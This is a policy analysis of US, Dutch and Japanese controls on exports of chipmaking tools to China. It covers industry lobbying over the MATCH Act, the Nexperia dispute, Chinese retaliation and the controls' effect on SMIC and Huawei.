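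The most drastic American threat against ASML, cutting off its light sources from San Diego, is hard to believe because it would damage the United States' own supply of AI chips. Without those light sources, ASML would struggle to build EUV machines for TSMC, Samsung or American chipmakers. A threat against Tokyo Electron is easier to believe, because American companies make many of the same tools. A monopolist is therefore harder to punish than a group of rivals, though easier to bargain with.

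Governments have more to lose than companies. CSIS mentions concern in Europe that the United States might respond to defiance with tariffs or by withholding weapons and intelligence. Fear of losing American protection restrains an ally only while it thinks that protection is reliable. In the same analysis, Benson and Linafelter point to recurring American threats to invade a NATO ally and conclude that domestic politics in the Netherlands and Japan now make closer cooperation harder. ChinaTalk draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same quarrels, arguing that if the allies didn't break with Washington over Greenland, they are unlikely to do so over a few lines of export regulation. Both could be right, because an ally can stay in the alliance and still approve more export licences.

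### Would the customer become a competitor?

A toolmaker might also hold back for fear of helping a future rival. SiCarrier, a state-owned Chinese toolmaker, shares an owner with two chipmakers, SwaySure and PST, which are among the leading Chinese customers of all five big toolmakers. The House Select Committee on the CCP expects the two chipmakers to use their foreign machines to speed SiCarrier's progress. A SiCarrier subsidiary has reportedly built a prototype DUV machine, which SMIC was testing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market," as IO+ reports.

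In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and posed no competitive threat, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He has a commercial reason to say so. Investors were more worried that July, when toolmakers' shares fell sharply on rumours of a Chinese DUV breakthrough, according to Huxiu.

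Even a company that fears Chinese rivals may decide to sell more. According to CSIS, in December 2025 China began requiring its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. A toolmaker that expects to lose its Chinese customers in five years, whatever it does, has a strong reason to sell to them now. It may also worry that refusing would give its Chinese rivals their first customers.

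Tokyo Electron faces this problem more urgently than ASML does. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, while CSIS estimates that Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs. Fear of Chinese competition therefore seems a weak restraint on both companies, because ASML has little of it and Tokyo Electron could respond to it by selling faster.

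### When other customers are waiting

Refusing a sale costs little if someone else will buy the machine. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that if China were shut out, "the fabs would be built somewhere else." There might be a "temporary hiccup," he said, but ASML's prospects for 2030 would not change much. Rick Wallace of KLA said something similar about customers who chose not to invest in China.

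This argument looks stronger in 2026 than it did when Wennink made it. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. The company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, but management still doesn't expect to meet demand in either year, according to Huxiu.

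But the boom doesn't replace every Chinese order. ASML expected most of its growth to come from EUV machines, which Chinese customers cannot buy. At the start of 2026 it forecast that sales of its other systems would stay about the same as in 2025. ASML may not quickly find another buyer for an immersion machine it can't ship to China, although it could perhaps move some staff and factory space to EUV. In the single-supplier model, the 4 that ASML earns from selling is now smaller, but still above zero.

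### What Washington has offered

The United States has compensated its allies mostly with exemptions and favours. The largest is the 33-country exemption of December 2024. An earlier favour came in December 2022, when BIS added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading lithography company, to the Entity List. CSIS thinks this probably helped win over the Netherlands and Japan. The listing protected ASML and Nikon from a possible competitor by making it harder for SMEE to buy foreign parts, and it cost the American taxpayer almost nothing.

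The House Select Committee on the CCP wants the United States to offer allies more, including lower tariffs and joint investment in chipmaking tools across the three markets. It couples this offer with a threat to impose American rules on allied tools if diplomacy fails. Toolmakers in all three countries lobby over these terms because the terms determine who bears the losses.

South Korea needed a different concession. Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips in large factories in China that depend on imported tools. The October 2022 rules could have cut off that supply, but shortly afterwards the Commerce Department gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations to keep buying American equipment for their advanced factories in China.

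In February 2023 Alan Estevez, who then oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, told a CSIS audience that the Korean companies with these authorisations would probably face "a cap on the levels that they can grow to". For NAND, the cap would be around the number of layers a factory had already reached, though it would also depend on what Chinese companies were doing. The Korean companies could keep their factories running but could not count on being allowed to modernise them.

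BIS revoked the standing authorisations of three foreign-owned factories at the end of 2025. CSIS reports that Samsung and SK hynix have since received temporary one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines. It mentions the waivers when discussing China's new rule on domestic equipment, but doesn't say which government granted them. If Beijing did, the two companies now need permission from both the US and China to equip the same factories.

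Short permissions suit Washington, which can ask for something each time one expires. They are less useful to chipmakers, which have to plan a factory's equipment years ahead. South Korea's experience also gives other allies a reason to discount American promises. In the single-supplier model, a payment of 2 is enough to stop a sale. But if the supplier thinks it has only a 40% chance of being paid, the offer is worth 0.8 and the supplier sells.

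## Who lobbies over these controls, and what have they won?

American toolmakers complain that their foreign rivals can still do business in China that they cannot. The clearest example is servicing tools in advanced Chinese factories, which ChinaTalk calls a major gap in the controls. Washington could even out the rules by restricting the foreign firms or by loosening the limits on American ones. Looser limits would earn the American firms more, but it is easier to ask Congress to hold their rivals to the same limits, because both parties support chip controls.

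American toolmakers don't want new restrictions on themselves, though, and the first version of the MATCH Act contained some. Freifeld, who covered the bill for Reuters in April 2026, writes that it upset the industry in the United States and abroad. Besides pressing allies to align, the first version added new countrywide bans and broad restrictions tied to particular Chinese companies.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that export limits would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. This is plausible, because a chipmaker that can buy an ASML machine has little reason to accept a worse Chinese one. But Beijing already requires factories to buy domestic tools, so ASML's sales can weaken the incentive to develop those tools without removing it. If ASML's chief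 executive is right that Chinese lithography makers have made little progress, they would still be far behind when they began to speed up.

Japanese toolmakers say less in public. They work mostly through trade bodies and METI, although Tokyo Electron's American subsidiary also has lobbyists in Washington.

Chip companies' interests depend on who their competitors and customers are. Micron, the American memory maker, has lobbied Congress to pass the MATCH Act, according to Newsquawk's *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The bill targets two of Micron's Chinese competitors, YMTC and the DRAM maker CXMT. Nvidia sells chips rather than tools, so it has more at stake in two companion bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in exports of AI chips, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips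 abroad.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Micron and Nvidia, opposes the Chip Security Act, objecting to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA 2026). SEMI, the trade association for toolmakers, has American, Dutch and Japanese members, so it can't easily support a bill that would help some of them and hurt others.

Campaign groups have lobbied for tighter controls. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, briefed congressional staff the week before a House committee voted on the MATCH Act. The day before the vote, it endorsed that bill and 14 others on export controls. The sponsors also had help from think tanks. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* quotes Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who called it "a prudent strategy" to work with allies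 before imposing controls on them.

The main dispute is over machines that Dutch and Japanese companies build themselves, but some of the campaign material is less careful about this. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) describes the gap in the controls as allies buying American technology and reselling it to China.

### What the lobbying registers record

The best lobbying figures are American, because US law makes lobbyists report every quarter how much they spent and on which issues, though not which side they took.

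Applied Materials (2026) reports spending $2.41 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and $3.34 million in 2025, about four times what it spent in 2019. It spent $760,000 in the first quarter of 2026, a little less than its quarterly average in 2025 (Quiver Quantitative, 2026). These totals also cover lobbying on taxes, tariffs and immigration, so we can't tell from them how much the company spent on export controls.

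Applied Materials' first-quarter filing mentions the MATCH Act, which its sponsors did not introduce until 2 April. ASML US (2026), the Dutch company's American subsidiary, signed a report on 17 April that seems to cover the same bill. Both companies therefore probably knew about the bill before it was public, and may have tried to influence its first version.

ASML appears to spend far less on lobbying in Washington than Applied Materials does. congress.wiki's *ASML US, LLC* lists about $280,000 across four reports, though that total may be incomplete. If those reports cover one year, the total is about a twelfth of what Applied Materials spent in 2025.

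The Semiconductor Industry Association lobbied much more widely. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026), which David Isaacs signed in July, lists a dozen export control bills about which it had contacted both houses of Congress, the White House and several departments. The report also lists a second MATCH Act, about workforce training, so searching the filings for that name will overstate how many concern export controls.

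ASML (2026) reports that it is listed in the EU's Transparency Register and the German parliament's register. One of its lobbying objectives for 2025 was to improve market access and "preserve our license to operate". The Dutch parliament's register shows which lobbyists hold a pass to the building but not how much they spend. Outsiders therefore know least about lobbying in The Hague, where ASML probably has the most influence.

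### What ASML won at home

In early 2024 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned that the company would grow elsewhere if it couldn't hire the people it needed in the Netherlands. Dutch politicians wanted to reduce immigration, cut a tax break for skilled foreign workers and limit the number of international students. In March the government announced Project Beethoven, a public investment of about €2.5 billion in housing, transport, technical education and the electricity grid in the Eindhoven region, where ASML is based. ASML soon agreed with the city on plans for a large expansion there.

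The warning was credible because ASML was deciding where to put thousands of new jobs and didn't have to move its existing factories, which would have been slow and expensive. The government could meet ASML's demands by spending money at home.

ASML had no such success on export controls, which the Dutch government extended twice within a year of announcing the Eindhoven package. Threatening to grow abroad would have been less useful against these controls, because American rules could still apply to ASML's machines in another country. The first extension let the company deal with The Hague instead of Washington, but the government wanted that too.

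IO+ reports criticism that the Dutch government has let Washington push it around even though ASML is Europe's strongest source of geopolitical leverage. But ASML sells almost nothing in Europe, so European governments can't offer it a home market to replace China's.

### How the MATCH Act changed in April 2026

Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who introduced the House bill, offered a much narrower version within three weeks. The table compares the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with the narrower version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which he took to the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April.

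| | Original bill | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered by name | Immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition, and tools for through-silicon vias (vertical connections through a chip) | None, but a product code still covers immersion DUV machines |
| Tools covered by product code | Everything under 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, unless officials exempt it | Everything under 3B001 and 3B002, but only one lithography entry from 3B993 |
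| Factories covered because of who owns them | Those of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers and many of their partners | Those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that were already under US restrictions, and those of Chinese toolmakers |
| Licences for exports | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Policy of denial | Licence required, with no policy of denial |
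| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |

Cryogenic etching cuts deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, which is useful for making NAND memory with many layers. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make the tools. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* calls the removal of these tools somewhat cosmetic, because existing controls already kept Chinese chipmakers from buying them.

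The effect of no longer naming cryogenic etching tools depends on whether existing controls cover every Chinese buyer. The substitute still includes any tool that already needs a licence for all of China under a presumption of denial. If cryogenic etching tools meet that description, removing their name changes nothing. If American rules block them only for certain factories, the change lets Lam and Tokyo Electron keep selling to the others. Officials could still add the tools later if they found that China didn't make comparable ones in large numbers.

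The shorter list of companies may matter more to toolmakers than any of the dropped tools. For example, the original bill would have covered the factories of a Chinese company that makes simple chips if the company had a joint research agreement with Huawei. Under the substitute, that agreement alone would not be enough, and toolmakers could keep selling the company many of their products.

The concession on servicing is less certain than it looks. The substitute drops the policy of denial, but it requires officials to certify each year that they review servicing licences "under the same standard". That phrase could mean the presumption of denial that the preceding clause requires for exports, or just that the United States and its allies should treat applications alike.

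ASML gained less than the etching companies. The substitute still covers its immersion machines throughout China, apparently regardless of their overlay, except those going to existing foreign-owned factories. ASML's main gains were the extra time and the softer wording on servicing, though it is not yet clear how much that wording will help.

### Who asked for the changes?

The two texts show what changed, and Freifeld reports that industry had objected before Baumgartner narrowed the bill. Neither she nor the lobbying reports identify which companies asked for particular changes. Lam and Tokyo Electron had the most to gain from dropping cryogenic etching, so they seem the most likely to have asked for it, but this is only an inference. Baumgartner could also have dropped it to win votes. Allied governments may have wanted the longer deadline as much as their companies did.

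Two provisions that the original bill lacked are better evidence of American toolmakers' influence. One forbids officials to extend the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The other says that the act doesn't direct officials to adopt controls that allies don't match in practice. Both address the American toolmakers' complaint almost exactly, and it's hard to see who else would have asked for them.

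Micron got much of what it wanted, since the substitute bill still covers CXMT and YMTC but no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong. A simpler explanation than lobbying is that both versions of the bill refer to a list in the 2023 defence act, which had already grouped CXMT, YMTC and SMIC together.

The committee amended the substitute and approved it by 36 votes to 8, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Baumgartner then proposed adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. His June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the 240 days and still requires licences for servicing, without a policy of denying them. Under it, officials must also consult allies when choosing which tools to cover, and may send some of their reports to Congress in confidence. The Dutch and Japanese governments have kept much of their cooperation with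 Washington private, so these changes may have been made with them in mind.

The companies may lose some of what they gained in the House. In November, Stanciuc still gave the deadline as 150 days, citing the bill's Senate sponsors.

### Do companies shape the rules?

Governments have often overridden companies, as Washington did with its October 2022 rules and The Hague did when it revoked licences for ASML machines.

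Industry opposition has not made Congress drop its bills either. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item from July, the tech industry strongly opposed the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The House committee advanced all three anyway, and senators planned to put them in the defence bill. The Senate did soften the AI Overwatch Act, cutting its ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China from two years to 18 months. The MATCH Act's terms had also become easier for its opponents.

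Companies have done better with the Trump administration. IO+ reports that the administration let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, a better result than any toolmaker has obtained. ChinaTalk reports that the government had not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking tools since December 2024. Toolmakers benefited from that pause, but lobbying may not have caused it, because the administration was negotiating with Beijing and had its own reasons to avoid new restrictions.

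In December 2026, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and needed changes before Congress could approve it, IO+ reports. Toolmakers had made much the same complaint in April, but there is no evidence that Gallego was acting for any of them. He still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China.

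## How does China raise the cost of cooperation for an ally?

China can't quickly replace ASML's machines, but it can withhold goods that allied countries need. Most of these goods, such as metals, magnets and basic chips, are cheap, but China is often the only large supplier.

In the single-supplier model, if Beijing threatens a penalty of 2, the supplying country's cost of refusing a sale rises from 4 in lost income to 6. If refusing gives it and four allies 3 each in security, the five countries gain 15 in total. Splitting the cost evenly would leave each country 1.8 better off. But if the supplier bears the whole cost, it loses 6 to gain 3, so it does better to sell.

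China loses nothing by making a threat unless it has to carry it out. If it does, Chinese exporters lose sales and their customers start looking for other suppliers.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company that grew out of the chip division of Philips, makes transistors, diodes and other simple components. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia's biggest factory is in Hamburg, but much of its assembly takes place in China.

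BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it issued the 50% ownership rule, which extended the restrictions to Nexperia after a 60-day grace period. The next day Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before.

Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) says the order barred the company for a year from relocating parts of the business or dismissing executives without government permission. The minister could also block or reverse company decisions. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites "serious governance shortcomings" and a risk that Europe would lose access to Nexperia's products in an emergency. The government later accused the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring assets, money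 and technology to a foreign entity.

On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting certain components. Three days later the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes within companies, suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. The Dutch government did not publicly announce its order until 12 October, eight days after Beijing had retaliated against it.

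### Did Washington ask for the intervention?

Karremans told MPs that no other country had put pressure on him. But according to minutes quoted in court papers, American officials told the Dutch at a meeting on 12 June that it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced" (DutchNews.nl, *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June*, 2025). The Americans reportedly also wanted more separation between Nexperia and Wingtech before they would exempt Nexperia from US controls (Morgan Lewis, *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures*, 2025).

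There were also reasons to intervene that had little to do with Washington. Zhang had ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies when it needed only about a third of that. The judges said this "bordered on recklessness". The court, not Karremans, removed Zhang after company officials brought a case.

The Americans had explained in June what would happen if Zhang stayed, so they did not have to press Karremans in September. The Dutch government also acknowledged that it had been trying to get Nexperia exempted from the American ownership rule. The misconduct might have justified intervention on its own, but Washington probably had a considerable influence on the timing and on the government's interest in who ran the company.

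### The cost to carmakers

Nexperia's chips are far less advanced than those the allies restrict, but cars need them for parts such as power windows and windscreen wipers. In November 2025 Honda cut its annual sales forecast from 3.62 million vehicles to 3.34 million. According to The Independent, Honda expected production cuts linked to chip shortages to reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen. The shortage explains only part of the 280,000-vehicle reduction in the forecast, since Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) also cites weak demand in Asia.

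Honda is Japanese and had no part in the dispute. In the model, the penalty falls on the country that refused China, but here much of it fell on a Dutch company's customers, wherever they were. That gave other governments and their carmakers a reason to press the Dutch government for a settlement and to find suppliers outside China.

### Who gave way?

The United States and China reached a trade truce at the end of October. BIS suspended its ownership rule, and China agreed to let Nexperia's Chinese factories resume exports. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, calling China's steps "a show of goodwill" in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

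The export block therefore helped undo a Dutch government measure within seven weeks. But Karremans gave up little by suspending it, because the court had already taken control away from Zhang and Wingtech. China's commerce ministry welcomed the suspension, but both Beijing and Wingtech still wanted the court's ruling reversed (Saha, 2025, *Wingtech demands reinstated control of Nexperia*). They have not succeeded, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company and kept its measures in place. The minister's order played no role in that decision, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

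The Netherlands also had to rely on a deal the United States negotiated. The Dutch held their own talks with Beijing, but their government credited that deal with getting China to announce that supplies would resume.

### Nexperia in late 2026

The dispute has split Nexperia in two. The Dutch side removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, effective 1 October 2025, because it no longer controlled them, and reported $1.18 billion of one-off losses for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). It is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese side lost its Dutch wafer supply and has had to find its own. Its top executive claimed that it was mass-producing chips on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch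 wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily.

Wingtech and Nexperia are suing each other, each in its home country. In May, Wingtech asked a court in Dongguan, in southern China, to award it 8 billion yuan and restore its control of Nexperia. The court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets in August. In November, Nexperia filed a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam, accusing Wingtech and others of building a rival supply chain. Wingtech rejects the allegations, according to the state media report *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (Global Times, 2026).

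On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop interfering in Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. Fines for disobeying can reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

The same ruling lets the court-appointed officials running Nexperia look for investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese companies while outside investors take control of the rest. The officials deny that they are currently preparing to sell a majority stake or split up the company. But if outside investors did take control, Wingtech's stake would fall below 50%, and the American ownership rule would not apply to Nexperia through Wingtech even if BIS brought the rule back.

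Beijing's measures did not protect Wingtech, the Chinese owner, from losses of its own. Yicai Global reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026 and that its shares lost more than 70% of their value during the year.

### Which measures were about chips?

China's main mineral controls began in July 2023 with gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optics. China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium. The timing of each measure hints at what provoked it.

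| Announced | Chinese measure | What came before it | Linked to chip controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | The Dutch rule on chipmaking tools, published on 30 June; Japan's, published in May | Probably |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | American chip rules of 2 December | Yes |
| 4 April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | American tariffs of 2 April | No |
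| 4 October 2025 | Export block on Nexperia's Chinese operations | The Dutch order and the American ownership rule | Partly |
| 9 October 2025 | Wider rare earth controls, including on some goods made abroad | The American ownership rule | Largely |
| 6 January 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports for Japan's military | Japanese remarks about defending Taiwan | No |
| 7 January 2026 | Anti-dumping investigation into a Japanese chipmaking gas | The same dispute over Taiwan | Probably not |

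Beijing said the 2023 controls did not target any country, much as Dutch and Japanese ministers said of their own. It also required export licences instead of banning exports. Exports of both metals stopped in August 2023 while officials processed the first applications, and later resumed. This let China show that it could cut off supply without permanently losing its customers.

The controls of October 2025 resembled American ones much more closely. They would have covered some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would also have had to review each sale for making advanced chips or the tools to produce them. ASML could have needed Beijing's permission for parts that contain Chinese magnets. China suspended the controls for a year under the truce, before the rule on foreign-made goods took effect.

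In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China then stopped buying Japanese seafood, discouraged travel to Japan and, in January, restricted dual-use exports to Japan. It also opened an investigation into dichlorosilane, a gas that factories use to deposit silicon films. The investigation affected the chip industry, but the timing suggests that Taiwan was the reason. Relaxing all of Japan's controls on chipmaking tools would not have settled that dispute.

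### The regulations of April 2026

China has also been writing its methods of retaliation into law. On 7 April 2026 the government published regulations on industrial and supply chain security, which took effect immediately. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun includes a translation in its guide, *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*.

Suppose Japan refuses a licence for a software update, and Tokyo Electron stops supporting a machine in a Chinese factory. Beijing could respond to Japan under Article 14, which covers foreign governments that take "discriminatory" measures against China. It could investigate, then restrict trade with Japan or charge special fees. Beijing could respond to Tokyo Electron under Article 15, which covers foreign companies that break off normal business with Chinese ones and harm China's supply chains. It could ban the company from trading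 with China, limit its investments there or forbid Chinese companies to deal with it. Article 16 would require even Tokyo Electron's subsidiary in China to carry out these measures.

The company might then have to break either Japanese or Chinese law. But Beijing can choose whether to act, and banning a toolmaker would deprive Chinese factories of its machines. A ban on Tokyo Electron is more plausible than one on ASML because Chinese firms already make competitive tools for some of the steps that Tokyo Electron's machines perform.

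Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) describes a companion regulation against foreign laws that China considers unlawfully extraterritorial. Zhong Lun points out that Chinese companies can also sue. A company in Nanjing recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign company that had stopped payments because of another country's sanctions.

### Beijing's argument

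The Chinese government argues that Washington is misusing national security to hold back Chinese industry and make other countries help. When BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The commerce ministry said in April that the MATCH Act would disrupt global chip supplies and that China would take "necessary measures" to protect its companies, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

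In July Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, argued on free-trade grounds that markets and business choices had formed global supply chains and that disrupting them "serves no one's interest" (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction has some merit, since the Dutch government makes it too. Chinese state media also quote the Dutch trade minister's objection that the United States sells China some advanced AI chips while asking its allies to restrict more tools. But China's own rare earth rules of October 2025 claimed authority over foreign goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. And when China blocked Nexperia's exports, it disrupted supply chains for carmakers that had no part in the dispute.

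### Did the threats change allied controls?

The Netherlands and Japan kept their 2023 controls after China restricted gallium and germanium, and both later added more tools. The best evidence of a direct threat over chipmaking tools is a September 2024 Bloomberg report that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of those tools. Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan still proposed more chip controls in January 2025 and began enforcing them in May.

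China may have had more influence on how much the allies restricted and what they said about it. As CSIS and Mayer Brown suggested, fear of retaliation may help explain why the January 2023 understanding stayed unpublished and why the allies' rules were narrower than America's. But both allies also had sales to protect and fewer legal powers, so we can't tell how much they narrowed their controls because of China.

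It is even harder to show that Chinese pressure has delayed controls. Japan added no chipmaking tools to its list in the first nine months of 2026, while China was punishing it over Taiwan. Japan may have been avoiding a second quarrel, or it may have disliked what Washington was asking for. A successful threat can also leave no public record, if officials drop a control before proposing it.

The Dutch government visibly backed down over Nexperia, where the harm was immediate and it gave up little by suspending its order. The United States also suspended a rule, even though it had far more bargaining power.

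### What the allies did to share the cost

In 2010, Japan learned the danger of relying on Chinese minerals when rare earth shipments stopped during a dispute over islands. The next year, a Japanese state agency and a trading company invested $250 million in Lynas, an Australian rare earth producer. Japan's dependence on China for rare earths has since fallen from about 90% to about 60%.

The allies have tried to do more of this together. The G7 set up a group in 2023 to coordinate responses to economic coercion, and the United States and Japan signed a framework on critical minerals in October 2025. But new mines and processing plants take years to build, and neither agreement would have covered Honda's losses when its chips ran out. In the model's terms, the allies have invested in reducing future penalties but have no regular way to share the losses from one imposed today.

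China could penalize companies for reducing their dependence on it. Zhong Lun warns that if a multinational moves a production line from China to Southeast Asia, Beijing might treat this as interrupting normal business under Article 15.

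## Have the shared controls slowed Chinese chipmaking, and for how long?

The controls have not stopped China from making advanced chips. SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022 and has improved them since. But the controls could still have partly succeeded if Chinese factories make fewer advanced chips than they otherwise would, discard more of them as faulty, pay more for each one, or reach each new generation later.

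No Chinese customer has ever received an EUV machine, and the ban seems to have held SMIC at roughly the 7 nm level. The limits on immersion machines came later and let many through, so their effect is harder to detect.

### What SMIC makes without EUV

SMIC makes the main processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones on N+3, its best process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as an improved 7 nm process, well short of TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5 nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took the processor apart and compared it with a budget phone chip made on N6, a TSMC process of the same class. SMIC packs transistors about as densely as TSMC does on N6, but only by relying much more on multiple patterning.

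To make the thin silicon ridges that form the transistors in its N+3 process, SMIC appears to print guide lines 128 nm apart, coat their sides with film and remove the guide lines, which leaves two lines for every original. Repeating these steps leaves four, 32 nm apart. Chipmakers elsewhere use this method too, but N+3 needs more of this kind of patterning overall, which raises its cost.

The finished processor performs about as well as the one in a leading Android phone did three years earlier. On one standard test, Apple's low-power core does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it about 5.4 times as efficient. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

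SMIC's 7 nm process also yields far fewer working chips per wafer than TSMC's equivalents, according to *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* in Tom's Hardware. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished AI processors, compared with about three months at TSMC.

The best evidence of delay is that SMIC has fallen further behind TSMC. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018, and SMIC followed about four years later. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, and six years later SMIC still has no true equivalent. The lag grew just as other chipmakers were switching to EUV, as expected under a complete EUV ban. But SMIC might have fallen further behind anyway, because each generation is harder to make than the last.

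China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. SMIC has kept expanding. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

The immersion limits may still have slowed that growth, because the EUV ban makes each immersion machine more valuable. ASML's best immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour. If a layer needs three exposures, the machine finishes only 110, so the factory needs three times as many machines for that layer.

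### How many AI chips does Huawei make?

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4%, generously assuming that Huawei makes two million chips. Huawei itself planned for at most 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips), including existing stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

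The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's share to fall to 2% in 2027 even if it doubles its output to four million chips. Nvidia's growth therefore accounts for much of the widening gap, so the falling share doesn't measure how well the controls work.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei most. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, although the shortage should ease towards 2030. The United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, so part of Huawei's difficulty comes from a control on finished chips. The tool controls probably also contribute by making it harder for CXMT to produce the memory in China.

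CXMT has nevertheless made progress with ordinary DRAM. Ahmad and Wagner found its memory in some Mate 80 phones, about one generation behind the Samsung memory in others. They estimated its density at roughly 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, slightly above the threshold for advanced DRAM in the American rule of December 2024.

YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before Washington restricted it in 2022. It is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). NAND makers such as YMTC add capacity largely by stacking layers, which depends more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography. But both companies still rely heavily on ASML, according to CSIS.

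### Why are Chinese AI models only months behind?

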